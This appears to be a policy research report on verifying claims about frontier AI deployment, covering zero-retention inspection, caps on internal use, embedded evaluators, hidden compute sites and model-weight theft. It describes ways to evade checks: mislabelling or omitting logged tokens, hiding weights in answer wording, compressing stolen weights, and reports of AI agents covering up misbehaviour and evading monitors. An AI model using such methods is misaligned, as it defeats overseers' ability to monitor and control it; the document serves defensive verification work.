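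The missing text is a much bigger problem when the inspector is checking for a forbidden use. Suppose 8 million of the 20 million sessions were under zero retention. If the inspector checked 3,000 of the other 12 million and found no violations, up to about 12,000 of those 12 million could still break the rule, at 95 per cent confidence. The check would provide no information about the 8 million, and anyone planning an attack would have a good reason to choose an account whose text the provider deletes.

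#### Judging a session before its text disappears

The provider can run a classifier while it still has the text, commit to the verdict and then delete the session. The inspector can't check an individual verdict later, but can test the system by sending sessions that the classifier should flag. If the classifier caught 285 of 300 such sessions, its true catch rate for sessions like those would probably be between 92 and 97 per cent. This test wouldn't expose a provider that had switched the classifier off for a few favoured accounts.

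Judging each session separately also misses tasks a user has split across sessions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this as a reason for Private Safety Processing, because the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers examine each interaction alone. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) lists the patterns the new system is meant to find, including repeated attempts to get past safeguards and coordination between accounts. When the system sends OpenAI a signal, the customer investigates it and can choose to share the text, for instance to appeal.

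Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst whom CBINEWS quotes, thinks this design is feasible but hard to verify. He points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining something from earlier sessions. Even without the original text, somebody has to store a trace of those sessions, and a verifier could ask for commitments to those traces. Gogia thinks Anthropic wants enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to leave the details of a case with the customer and have the provider hold the alert.

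A provider can go further and run inference that it can't read itself. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian company, uses confidential computing to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or leak anything. In principle, a similar system could run an agreed classifier inside the protected machine and release only the classifier's result. Auditors would check the classifier's code, and nobody would need to see the text.

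| Arrangement | What remains after the session | What an inspector can say about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps the text for a fixed period | Text, account, time and token counts | What the model produced and often its target, until the provider deletes the text |
| Zero retention | Account, time and token counts | The probable kind of work |
| Zero retention with text under the customer's control | The same, plus a safety signal | Whether software raised an alarm; more if the customer cooperates |
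| Inference the provider can't read | Usage counts and evidence of which software ran | Nothing, unless that software included a classifier |

#### Whether the text has really gone

A verifier may also want to know whether a provider deletes what it promises to delete. Vercel, which routes requests to many AI providers, has introduced a label for providers whose zero-retention claims have passed an audit. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* that an independent security firm must examine the provider's code and infrastructure, test how it handles live traffic and publish the findings. The first three providers, Baseten, Modal and Wafer, had begun their audits by 26 November.

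In *Dragos Canary Study*, McDaniel (2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested AI providers from the outside by sending them nearly 2 million prompts containing bait. Within hours, somebody tried to use Amazon cloud keys stolen from the bait, and Dragos found three providers that intruders had breached. McDaniel, whose employer GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, concludes that zero retention is "a promise, not a control". But an intruder could copy prompts as they arrive even if the provider keeps nothing, so the study is better evidence that outsiders can obtain prompts than that the providers broke their retention promises. An inspector could use the same kind of bait to test a provider's claims.

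Providers can also change the terms. PromptArmor, which tracks software vendors' use of AI models, reports that Anthropic added terms for certain models on 8 June 2026, a day before it launched Fable 5. The terms permit human safety review and override zero-retention commitments. Two days later, the workplace software company Glean introduced its own addendum on limited retention. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. A verifier could therefore ask a developer to offer its most dangerous model only to customers who accept some form of inspection.

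### The surveillance objection

A system that can judge the purpose of requests can also monitor the people who send them, who may be asking about an illness, a divorce or a political campaign. Cankaya expects an inspection system to screen millions of jobs a day even if it samples only a small share. He also wants the parties to be able to reprogram the screening as rules change, without new hardware. A government that installed the system to look for weapons and fraud could therefore use a software update to make it look for the organisation of protests too. Cankaya's sample forbidden uses already include covert influence campaigns, and an authoritarian state might apply that label to an opposition group that keeps its members' names secret.

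In Cankaya's design, the sealed computers would send a foreign verifier only the information both parties had agreed to share. If changes to the screening code also needed both parties' consent, neither government could quietly add a new category. These limits would do little to protect users if both governments wanted to monitor the same people, or if a developer's own government demanded the same records under domestic law. Publishing the list of forbidden uses would at least let users see what the inspectors were looking for.

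Another reply is that providers already scan requests for misuse, so an inspector who checked the results would add little surveillance. This is partly true, but a state that misjudges a customer can prosecute them, which is more serious than a company closing their account. With 20,000 false alarms a month, even a small chance that each one reached the police would put innocent people at risk. Hiding names does not always protect people either. *Clio* warns that summaries can reveal sensitive information about a community without identifying anyone in it. A cluster about asylum claims from one small town could do this.

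Customers who fear inspection may also go elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes companies' growing worry about their intellectual property. If these companies moved sensitive work to models on their own machines, the inspector could no longer see it.

The objection is strongest against broad categories that depend on a person's beliefs or motives, and weaker against a rule like the invented developer's. To apply that rule, the software has to establish whether the code works and whether the target's owner agreed to a test, but it doesn't need to record the user's opinions. The parties could also limit screening to models dangerous enough to need restricted access, so that nobody would be screened for asking an ordinary chatbot about a divorce. Customers whose sessions raised an alarm would still need a way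 to see and answer the accusation before their names left the sealed computers.

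## Checking use inside the developer

Many of the checks so far rely on customers and their bills. When the developer's own staff use the model, nobody outside the company pays for the tokens or holds a second record of them. An inspector therefore can't check the invented developer's reported figure of 1.5 trillion internal tokens with customers.

### What is missing when the developer is the user

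When a company sells access to a model, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals, so governments learn only what the company chooses to tell them. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data in real time.

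Staff also have much wider permissions than customers. A customer's requests go through a gateway that limits and logs them. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other tools or choose a helpful-only version. An internal AI agent may be able to read the company's code, change experimental code and start training runs.

Comparing accounts with permissions reveals less about staff than about customers, because the invented declaration permits all the developer's staff to use the model and almost any staff account passes. The inspector would learn more from a list of people who could use the model without leaving a normal record. Engineers who run the model servers can send requests to them directly, and engineers who run the logging software can alter an entry before the next hourly commitment. The list should be short, and nobody on it should be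 able to do both. The developer can shorten it by letting only the serving software read the weights file. Any other attempt to read the file would then leave an entry that somebody has to explain.

AI agents can make it hard to tell who the user is. If an engineer starts one agent, which starts ten more, each of which starts another ten, the log gains 111 sessions. At the average session length given in the declaration, they use about 44 million tokens, though the engineer wrote only the first instruction. Each session's record should identify the session that started it, so that the inspector can trace the work back to a person. The inspector can't do this if the agents log in through an account that several teams share.

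Agents also shouldn't be able to edit the records of their own work. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires quarterly summaries. Both laws use the word "extensively" to describe the internal use that triggers some duties, but neither defines the word. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act sets out how developers that sign it can comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act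 (AIREA), would add a national regime in the United States. The table follows Kwon and Casper's account of the four as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | What it provides on internal use | What a verifier would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days; protection for some whistleblowers | The underlying data, an independent check and a register of developers |
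| RAISE Act | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | The underlying data, an independent check, protection for whistleblowers and a list of internal systems |
| EU AI Act and Code | A general safety framework; reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | A detailed report on a model that the developer hasn't put on the market |
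| AIREA (bill) | Power for regulators to request code, data and weights | Any means of enforcement until the developer releases the system |

The EU's AI Act may cover a model that its developer never releases. Kwon and Casper note that the Act applies to AI systems a company puts into service for its own use, and that the main exception is for systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A company that also used its unreleased model to write ordinary business software would struggle to claim that exception, but one that used the model only for AI research might try, and it could dispute where research ends and operations begin.

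Measure 7.1 of the Code comes closest to requiring developers to describe internal use. In their report on a model, developers must explain "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But the report is due when the model goes on the market. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so under this rule a regulator might not have received the description until the release.

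None of these provisions would establish whether the invented developer had kept to its cap. A summary of catastrophic risk could be accurate without mentioning whether staff used 18 or 28 per cent of all tokens. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer must disclose about internal deployments. The reports still help a verifier somewhat, because each one puts a statement on record that later evidence could contradict.

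### Which disclosures a log could confirm

Charnock and colleagues fill this gap with 15 example disclosures about models that a developer uses for its own sensitive work. They designed these for public documents and for confidential reports under the same laws. The table groups the disclosures by the evidence that could confirm them.

| Disclosure | What logs or tests could confirm | What needs people or documents |
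|---|---|---|
| Share of internal inference that runs on these models | Nearly all of it, from token counts and fingerprints of the weights | Which models belong in the category |
| Who has access | Number of accounts, their permissions and their owners' seniority | Whether people share accounts |
| Kinds of task | A rough sorting of sessions | What the company did with the results |
| How long the models work without human steering | Time between messages from a person's account | Whether a person wrote them, and whether anyone was watching |
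| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | Who approved each change, and when | Whether the reviewer understood it |
| Prohibited uses | Refused attempts, and some violations | The policy, and the reasons for any exceptions |
| Scores on capability and alignment tests | The scores, if the inspector reruns the tests | Whether the tests measure what matters |
| Relation to the company's public models, and differences in capability | Whether the weights differ | Training records and staff explanations |
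| Safeguards, and how the company tested them | Whether monitoring was on during each session | Test reports, or preferably a new test |
| Staff rules, behaviours of concern, planned responses and reviews of practice | Very little | Policies, incident reports and interviews |

The first item can't show whether the invented developer kept to its cap, because that item is a share of *internal* inference, while the cap limits internal use as a share of *all* tokens.

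A log can sometimes refute a disclosure that it can't confirm. Suppose the developer says that experts review every change its agents make to the training software, and the log shows that one engineer approved 400 changes in an eight-hour day. That is an average of 72 seconds per change, so the inspector has good reason to doubt the claim. If the engineer had approved only four changes, the log would be consistent with a careful review, but also with an engineer who approved them without reading them. To tell the difference, the inspector could pick one change and ask the engineer to explain it.

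Charnock and colleagues expect companies to have reasonable objections to disclosure. Rivals could infer from figures on computation that a large training run is under way, and competitors might move chips to internal work if they learned that another company had done so. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish general summaries and give the details to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. This protects the companies' secrets, but the public then has to rely on the people who see the details.

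### Outsiders inside the company

Someone has to go inside the developer to collect evidence from people and documents. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

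#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to redact some sensitive information. METR had less freedom in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication (METR, 2026).

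METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what outsiders can do with this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

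The study also shows how a developer can limit what outsiders verify. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capability and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. This check was the part of the study most like an audit of a usage claim. Anthropic has said it wants embedded evaluators to monitor such figures.

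Outsiders can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. A reader of the public version alone could not have reached that view. The same comparison could expose a developer that told the public its internal use was "under 20 per cent" while its staff were estimating 19 to 22.

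#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their own terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms for all four.

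| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, including during internal use | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of its monitoring is also planned | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to redactions |
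| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its researchers work at OpenAI with their own software | Some findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

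Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's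 promise.

Two of the restrictions would matter a lot for a claim about internal use. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a research team was logging its work under a customer's name. Apollo could use the tip to decide which records to examine, but it could publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could, however, say publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, so it couldn't tell the public about a breach that involved one, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings in full.

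As announced, none of the four assessments measures how much OpenAI uses its models internally. Apollo's comes closest because it will test, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will need records of that use, and an inspector checking a cap would need many of the same records.

#### Designs for a permanent arrangement

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would start by assessing how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. An assessor who is always present could also watch the log as it grows, which would make it harder for the company to prepare a month of clean records for an inspection. GovAI also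 wants assessors to have a clear way to escalate disputes with the company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) organises the work around specific safety claims, which the developer makes and the evaluators try to verify or refute. An inspector could handle a deployment claim the same way. But Apollo wrote its principles for models that deceive their developers, and a cap on internal use also has to work when the developer deceives its assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw, but a developer could use the time to prepare an explanation for missing records.

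#### What outsiders have published

METR has published most of the results so far. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the strongest models in use inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. In October, METR published a similar test of OpenAI's system, conducted with Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. These tests matter for usage claims because an agent that can evade the monitor may also be able to keep its sessions out of the monitor's records.

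Apollo's and Transluce's reports are unlikely before 2027. None of the published work confirms what share of a company's computation or tokens goes to internal use.

### Testing the cap on internal use

The invented developer reports internal use of 18.75 per cent of all tokens, against its cap of 20 per cent. It could hide a breach by labelling just over 100 billion internal tokens, or 1.25 per cent of the total, as customer use. Staff would use that many tokens if they started about 75 chains a day like the 111-agent chain described earlier.

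An inspector can look for mislabelled sessions in the customer records. In a breach of this kind, more than 1.54 per cent of the 6.5 trillion tokens recorded as customer use would really be the developer's. The inspector could pick tokens at random from those records and trace the sessions they came from. If the inspector could recognise every disguised session, 194 checks that found none would give 95 per cent confidence that the developer's share was below 1.54 per cent. If the inspector recognised only one in ten, about 1,950 checks would be needed.

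An embedded assessor could also work backwards from the developer's finished work. The assessor would pick a change to the training software, a new dataset or a research result, find the sessions that produced it and check how the developer had labelled them. At the point of breach, the mislabelled tokens are only about one in 65 of the customer tokens but one in 16 of the developer's true internal tokens. If the assessor could pick pieces of work in proportion to the tokens each used, 47 traces would have a 95 per cent chance of finding some of the mislabelled use. This method can also expose sessions missing from the log, but it fails if the developer keeps the results of its hidden research somewhere the assessor can't look.

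The inspector can still reach a verdict when some tokens are mislabelled by mistake. Suppose the inspector traces 3,000 tokens labelled as customer use and finds that 20 came from internal sessions. The best estimate is that about 43 billion tokens are mislabelled, and the true figure is probably below 60 billion, so the cap holds. If the inspector finds 40, the estimate is 87 billion, but the true figure could easily exceed 100 billion. The inspector would then have to check more sessions or report an inconclusive result.

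Mislabelled and missing tokens also have to share the same margin. If *M* is the number of internal tokens recorded as customer use and *U* the number left out of the log, the developer has kept to its cap only if:

*M* + 0.8*U* ≤ 100 billion

Missing tokens count for slightly less than mislabelled ones because they also raise the total. An inspector who separately established that fewer than 100 billion tokens were mislabelled and fewer than 125 billion were missing could still overlook a breach. For example, 60 billion mislabelled and 50 billion missing tokens would together use up the whole margin, although each figure is well below its own limit.

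If the inspector split the margin equally between mislabelled and missing tokens, 388 clean checks could show that fewer than 50 billion tokens were mislabelled. The inspector would also have to show that fewer than 62.5 billion were missing, which is less than 1 per cent of the declared total. Compute accounting can't measure use that precisely, as the earlier section showed.

A developer that wanted to be believed could leave a wider margin below the cap. If it kept internal use to 15 per cent, breaking the cap would take 400 billion mislabelled tokens or 500 billion missing ones. About 50 clean checks would rule out that much mislabelling. The 500 billion missing tokens would be close to what auditors might eventually detect. Dean and Larsen are aiming for an error of about 6 per cent, and 6 per cent of the developer's chip time, at 15 per cent utilization, could process about 580 billion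 tokens. The wider margin would leave the developer's own researchers with 300 billion fewer tokens a month.

### Models that staff must wait to use

A developer might instead promise to delay internal use. Lifland and colleagues, for example, propose that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. To check such a promise, an inspector needs to know when training ended and when staff first used the model for research.

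A developer in a hurry would want to backdate the end of training. The parties can prevent this by starting the nine months when the verifier receives the fingerprint of the finished weights. The developer can't send a valid fingerprint until those weights exist, and sending it late only makes its own staff wait longer. Each internal session's record would name the fingerprint of the model it used, and the inspector could rerun a sample to confirm that an old model had produced the output.

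Further training complicates the rule. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can keep fine-tuning internal models and connecting them to other systems without marking the clear versions that customers expect. If every change to the weights restarts the nine months, even a minor safety fix has to wait. If small updates are exempt, a developer could make one every month, and the model would have had nine months of new training by the end of the delay. New tools and instructions can also make a model better at research without changing its fingerprint.

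Use may also begin before training ends. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff widely used Mythos "during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's statement that researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A rule that covered only finished models would miss both. The ban should also cover every unfinished version, with an exception for testing, because a developer has to run a new model to learn whether it is dangerous.

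That exception creates a labelling problem like the one under the cap. The invented declaration allows only one model, but suppose a later declaration adds a second model, which staff may test but not use for research. The log records 15 billion tokens of tests, or about 37,500 sessions. Unlike under the cap, a single research session labelled as a test would break the promise, and even if 3,000 random checks found none, there could still be about 37 in the log. The inspector would do better to have software read every session. Even if the software used a model as large as the developer's own, this would add only about 0.2 per cent to the month's tokens.

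Software might still struggle to distinguish a test from research. Asking the new model to speed up a training program is a reasonable test of its ability, but it may also produce a faster training program. The inspector could check whether the company used the result. The parties could also require staff to run such tests on old or invented programs, so that a good answer would be of little use to the company.

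Encrypting the finished weights would provide stronger evidence than a log. The developer and the verifier could each hold half of the key, with the verifier releasing its half after nine months. Testing would have to take place before encryption or on machines that both sides control. But the developer's training cluster would have held the weights unencrypted, and the developer could use a copy made then without the verifier's half of the key.

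## Use that takes place outside the monitored channels

Even if the hypothetical developer's log is complete and accurate, the declaration could be false, because the developer also stated that the weights ran nowhere else. A copy running at another site would leave no trace in the declared data centre's log, network taps or power readings.

Running the model elsewhere takes chips and a copy of the weights, so a verifier can look for either.

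### How small a hidden site can be

If the invented model has no parameters beyond its 200 billion active ones, its weights take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. One server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can hold them, and running the model on that server once would break the promise about other sites. Exceeding the 20 per cent cap would take 125 billion unrecorded internal tokens. About 130 of the developer's chips could process that many in a month at 15 per cent utilization, or about 65 chips at 30 per cent.

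Sites of that size are almost impossible to find from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how much harder a site is to detect as it gets smaller. The paper measures size in H100-equivalents, and the invented developer's chips are about as fast as an H100.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible outside | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
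|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, even though nobody was trying to hide them. If a state is actively concealing its chips, they think nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

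*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea for a training run. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the finished site, but they might well detect its construction, since only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. The biggest obstacle is repair. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to use an underground site or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building.

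The repair problem is less serious for inference, because one failed server doesn't have to stop the others. Microsoft left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, though none of the servers contained AI chips. A state that only wanted to run a model in secret would also need far fewer chips than one training a model.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

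*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none are removed. They could also verify roughly where newer chips are by timing their replies to servers in known places, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

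Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all the most advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips sold before tracking begins are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million, which would still be enough for more than 7,000 hidden sites of 130 chips each.

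Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it went next, and a seller that can't inspect its customer can't reliably tell a verifier either. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed, a buyer based in Singapore. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, but that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

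The United States has a stronger system for arms exports, the Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check buyers before granting a licence and can check again after delivery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests similar checks for AI chips, along with monitoring of customs, financial and electricity records. Economists have similarly used electricity figures to question China's reported growth. The paper also describes how a state could evade each check. It could buy through shell companies, use older or locally made chips, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use would be harder to notice.

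### Copied weights

Copying the weights is the most serious of these routes because one successful copy defeats most of the other checks. Whoever has the copy can run it on openly rented chips. The original gateway receives none of the requests, so the developer can't refuse them, record them or cancel the user's account. The user can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

To copy the model, someone has to reach the unencrypted weights and get them out of the building. An intruder might leave an unexpected entry in the weights file's access log or cause a large outgoing data transfer. An employee who uses a portable drive might leave only the unexpected log entry.

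#### Weights hidden in the model's answers

An intruder who controlled the inference server could smuggle the weights out gradually by hiding pieces of them in the wording of ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit this with Token-DiFR, the replay test described earlier. Hiding data in an answer replaces some of the tokens the model would have chosen, so a separate server can look for hidden data by running the test on a random sample of answers.

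The intruder can still hide information wherever the test would accept more than one token. If *A*ₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position *t*, an answer can carry at most this many hidden bits:

*C* = Σₜ log₂ |*A*ₜ|

A token position can carry information only if more than one token is acceptable there, and two acceptable tokens allow one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 per cent of positions.

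The experiments covered four open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and used 500 prompts. For the largest, the test limited the leak to less than 0.5 per cent of the information the answers could otherwise have carried. If a data centre sent out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.01 in one place and 0.01 per cent in another.

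The estimate of more than six months assumes that the thief can't compress the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of its size and restored most of its performance with a little extra training. Ordinary users need a compressed model that runs efficiently straight away, but a thief can repair it later. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut 200 days to less than two weeks, and the 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues consider possible would cut it to two days.

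The time needed to steal a model also depends on how much text the developer sends out. If a tenth of the hypothetical developer's 8 trillion monthly tokens were output, and each output token could carry 0.1 hidden bits (the earlier estimate for the network tap), about 10 gigabytes could leak each month. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than eight years, or about six months with 16-fold compression.

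Rinberg and colleagues point out that a slow theft may be worthless if the model is out of date by the time the thief has all of it. That applies to a commercial rival that wants the best model available, but an old model could still write attack code, so a slow theft would still undermine a promise about who can use the model.

#### When the developer makes the copy

This defence is designed for an intruder who has taken over the inference server but can't physically enter the building. It also relies on a trustworthy log and an uncompromised server for the reruns. A dishonest developer's staff can carry the weights out on a drive instead of hiding them in answers. The developer may also have copied them during training, before the verifier installed anything. To rule out such copies, the verifier would have to monitor every link, door and storage device from the moment the weights existed.

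A watermark, a pattern hidden in a model's weights, could help show where a stolen model came from. Brown and colleagues found this method cheap and fairly robust. A developer could mark each site's copy differently to find out which site had leaked the model. But somebody would first have to obtain the stolen weights, and a dishonest developer could leave the watermark out of its secret copy.

### Derived and published models

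Someone who can't get the weights can instead distill the restricted model, as described earlier, by training another model on its answers. This requires many answers and enough chips to train on them. The requests may leave a pattern in the account records, but after training, the new model runs without contacting the original.

Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the models they imitate. The copy may therefore lack the skill that made the original dangerous, or it may keep just enough of it to be dangerous too. An inspector could compare the two models' answers, but similar answers wouldn't prove distillation, because both models might have been trained on similar data.

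The drafters could extend the invented declaration to any model trained on the restricted model's answers (a practice called distillation), but the developer would then be making a promise about its customers' private training runs, which it can't see. A narrower promise to look for distillation and report it would be easier to keep and to check.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer make any claim about who can use the model. Anyone can download the weights, share them and run them without an account, and withdrawing the file doesn't erase existing copies. The developer can still make claims about its own service, but these would be little evidence of the model's total use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models. If a company published a model distilled from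 a restricted one, access controls on the original would no longer limit who could use whatever skills the published model had acquired.

### Partners outside the agreement

The developer could also give the weights to a partner that the agreement doesn't cover, such as a government laboratory or a cloud company in a state that hasn't joined. The partner may be entitled to own its chips without reporting them, and the inspector can't demand entry. The transfer may still leave evidence such as a contract, payments, a large outgoing file, or travel records for the engineers who installed the model.

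The invented developer would break its promise as soon as a partner ran the weights, but proving the violation would be difficult without help from the partner's government. Baker and colleagues suggest that states use export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in countries that cooperate. They also suggest making cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations on their own machines or territory. If a government didn't report a violation it could reasonably have noticed, the verifier could suspect that the government was involved.

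### Exempted military and classified use

If an agreement exempts military or classified work, that use is legal, and the verifier can only check whether it stays within the exemption. Harack and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret purposes, and call the resulting conflict a "transparency-security tradeoff". Evidence of compliance may also reveal what a state most wants to hide. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

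A verifier that can't look inside an exempt site could still limit its size. Inspectors could count the chips that went in, seal the site and watch for chips being added. If the invented developer's exempt site had fewer than about 65 chips and utilization couldn't exceed 30 per cent, the site alone couldn't process enough tokens to break the cap. Inspectors couldn't tell from the chip count what the tokens were used for.

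The site would also hold a copy of the weights that inspectors could not monitor, and its staff could pass the weights to others. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Separate buildings would let inspectors see the civilian chips without being exposed to military secrets.

### What people can reveal

Technical checks can't find a copy of a model that an employee took years ago, but someone who knows about it might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. A secret data centre would also involve builders, guards, chip suppliers and the staff who approved the invoices.

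A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each of *n* people independently had a chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1 per cent, this is about 99 per cent for 500 people but only 10 per cent for ten. Real employees' decisions aren't independent, since they share loyalties and may all fear the same punishment. A hidden training project might need hundreds of people, but a handful could run a finished model on a container of chips. Even fewer would be needed if AI agents took over their work.

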